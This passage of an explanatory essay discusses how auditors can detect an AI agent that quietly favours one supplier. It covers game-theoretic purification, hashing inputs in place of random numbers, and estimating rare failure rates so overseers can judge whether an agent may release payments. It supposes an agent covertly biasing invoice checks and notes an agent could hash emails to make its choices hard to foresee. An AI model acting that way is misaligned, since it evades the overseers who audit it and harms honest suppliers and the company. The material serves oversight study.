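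In the invoice audit, the auditor may want to know whether the agent spares a particular supplier. If the agent checks 2.5% of his invoices instead of the required 5%, she needs about 500 of his invoices to notice. A supplier who sends ten a month could be favoured for four years before she noticed. If she tests 200 suppliers at the 5% significance level, she will wrongly suspect about ten honest ones. A stricter threshold avoids that, but in the example with the two firms it would raise the number of draws needed from 780 to about 2,000.

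A correct overall rate doesn't prove that chance decided anything. The agent could split contracts evenly between two firms and still give all the profitable ones to one firm. To detect this, the auditor has to compare similar contracts, which leaves fewer draws in each comparison.

### Unpredictable without a generator

An agent with no source of random numbers may still be hard for others to predict, so it may not avoid these problems. The purification theorem, which the economist John Harsanyi published in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (1973), shows how players who never randomise can look to each other exactly as if they did, because each acts on private details that the others can't see.

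The guard with two targets illustrates this. Without private details, he should stand at the first target with probability 3/4. Now suppose that each night one post is slightly less comfortable than the other. The extra discomfort of standing at the first target is equally likely to be any value between −0.1 and 0.1, and only the guard knows tonight's value. The attacker has a similar private preference about which target to raid. In equilibrium, the guard follows a fixed rule and stands at the first target whenever the extra discomfort is below about 0.052. He is there on 76% of nights without ever tossing a coin, and the attacker can't predict which ones.

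If the costs range only from −0.01 to 0.01, the cut-off falls to about 0.005 and the share to 75.1%. As the private differences shrink to zero, the share approaches the 3/4 of the original mixed strategy. Harsanyi's result covers almost all games of this kind, as long as each player's private details are independent of the others'. Aumann, Katznelson and colleagues (1983), in *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies*, proved a related result: under fairly weak conditions on what players know, a player can replace any mixed strategy with some pure strategy and hardly change anyone's average payoff, whatever the other players do. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, apply Harsanyi's idea to games in which players move in turn, as agents usually do.

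A language model at temperature zero also follows a fixed rule, but whether it approves an invoice may depend on the invoice, three emails and the day's exchange rates. Someone who can't see these inputs may be able to predict only how often it approves. An agent that runs code could deliberately make its choices this hard to predict by hashing the latest email and treating the result as a random number.

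*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) uses hashing to replace the coin flips in programs that accept or reject each case with some probability. An ordinary hash would give two nearly identical applicants unrelated numbers. The method therefore first sorts cases into groups so that two applicants who differ by 1% have only a 1% chance of landing in different groups, then hashes the group. In the invoice audit, the hash function would have to be secret, which would in effect make it a seed. A supplier who knew the function could check whether his invoice was due for an audit, change a few details if it was, and try again. At an audit rate of 5%, the first change that moved the invoice to a new group would usually be enough to avoid the audit.

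If an agent has no random number generator, an overseer who records its inputs can still replay its decisions, but she can't foresee next month's decisions because next month's emails don't exist yet. She also still has to estimate how often the agent will fail, though the inputs are now the only source of chance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies this case in very small models that always choose the top-scoring token. It compares methods for estimating how often random inputs will lead to a particular token, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The paper's own method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but an older method, which tends to overestimate, could do better when underestimates counted for much more. An overseer deciding whether an agent may release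 payments would probably prefer the older method, because a false alarm means some extra checking, while a missed failure could lose the company the money.
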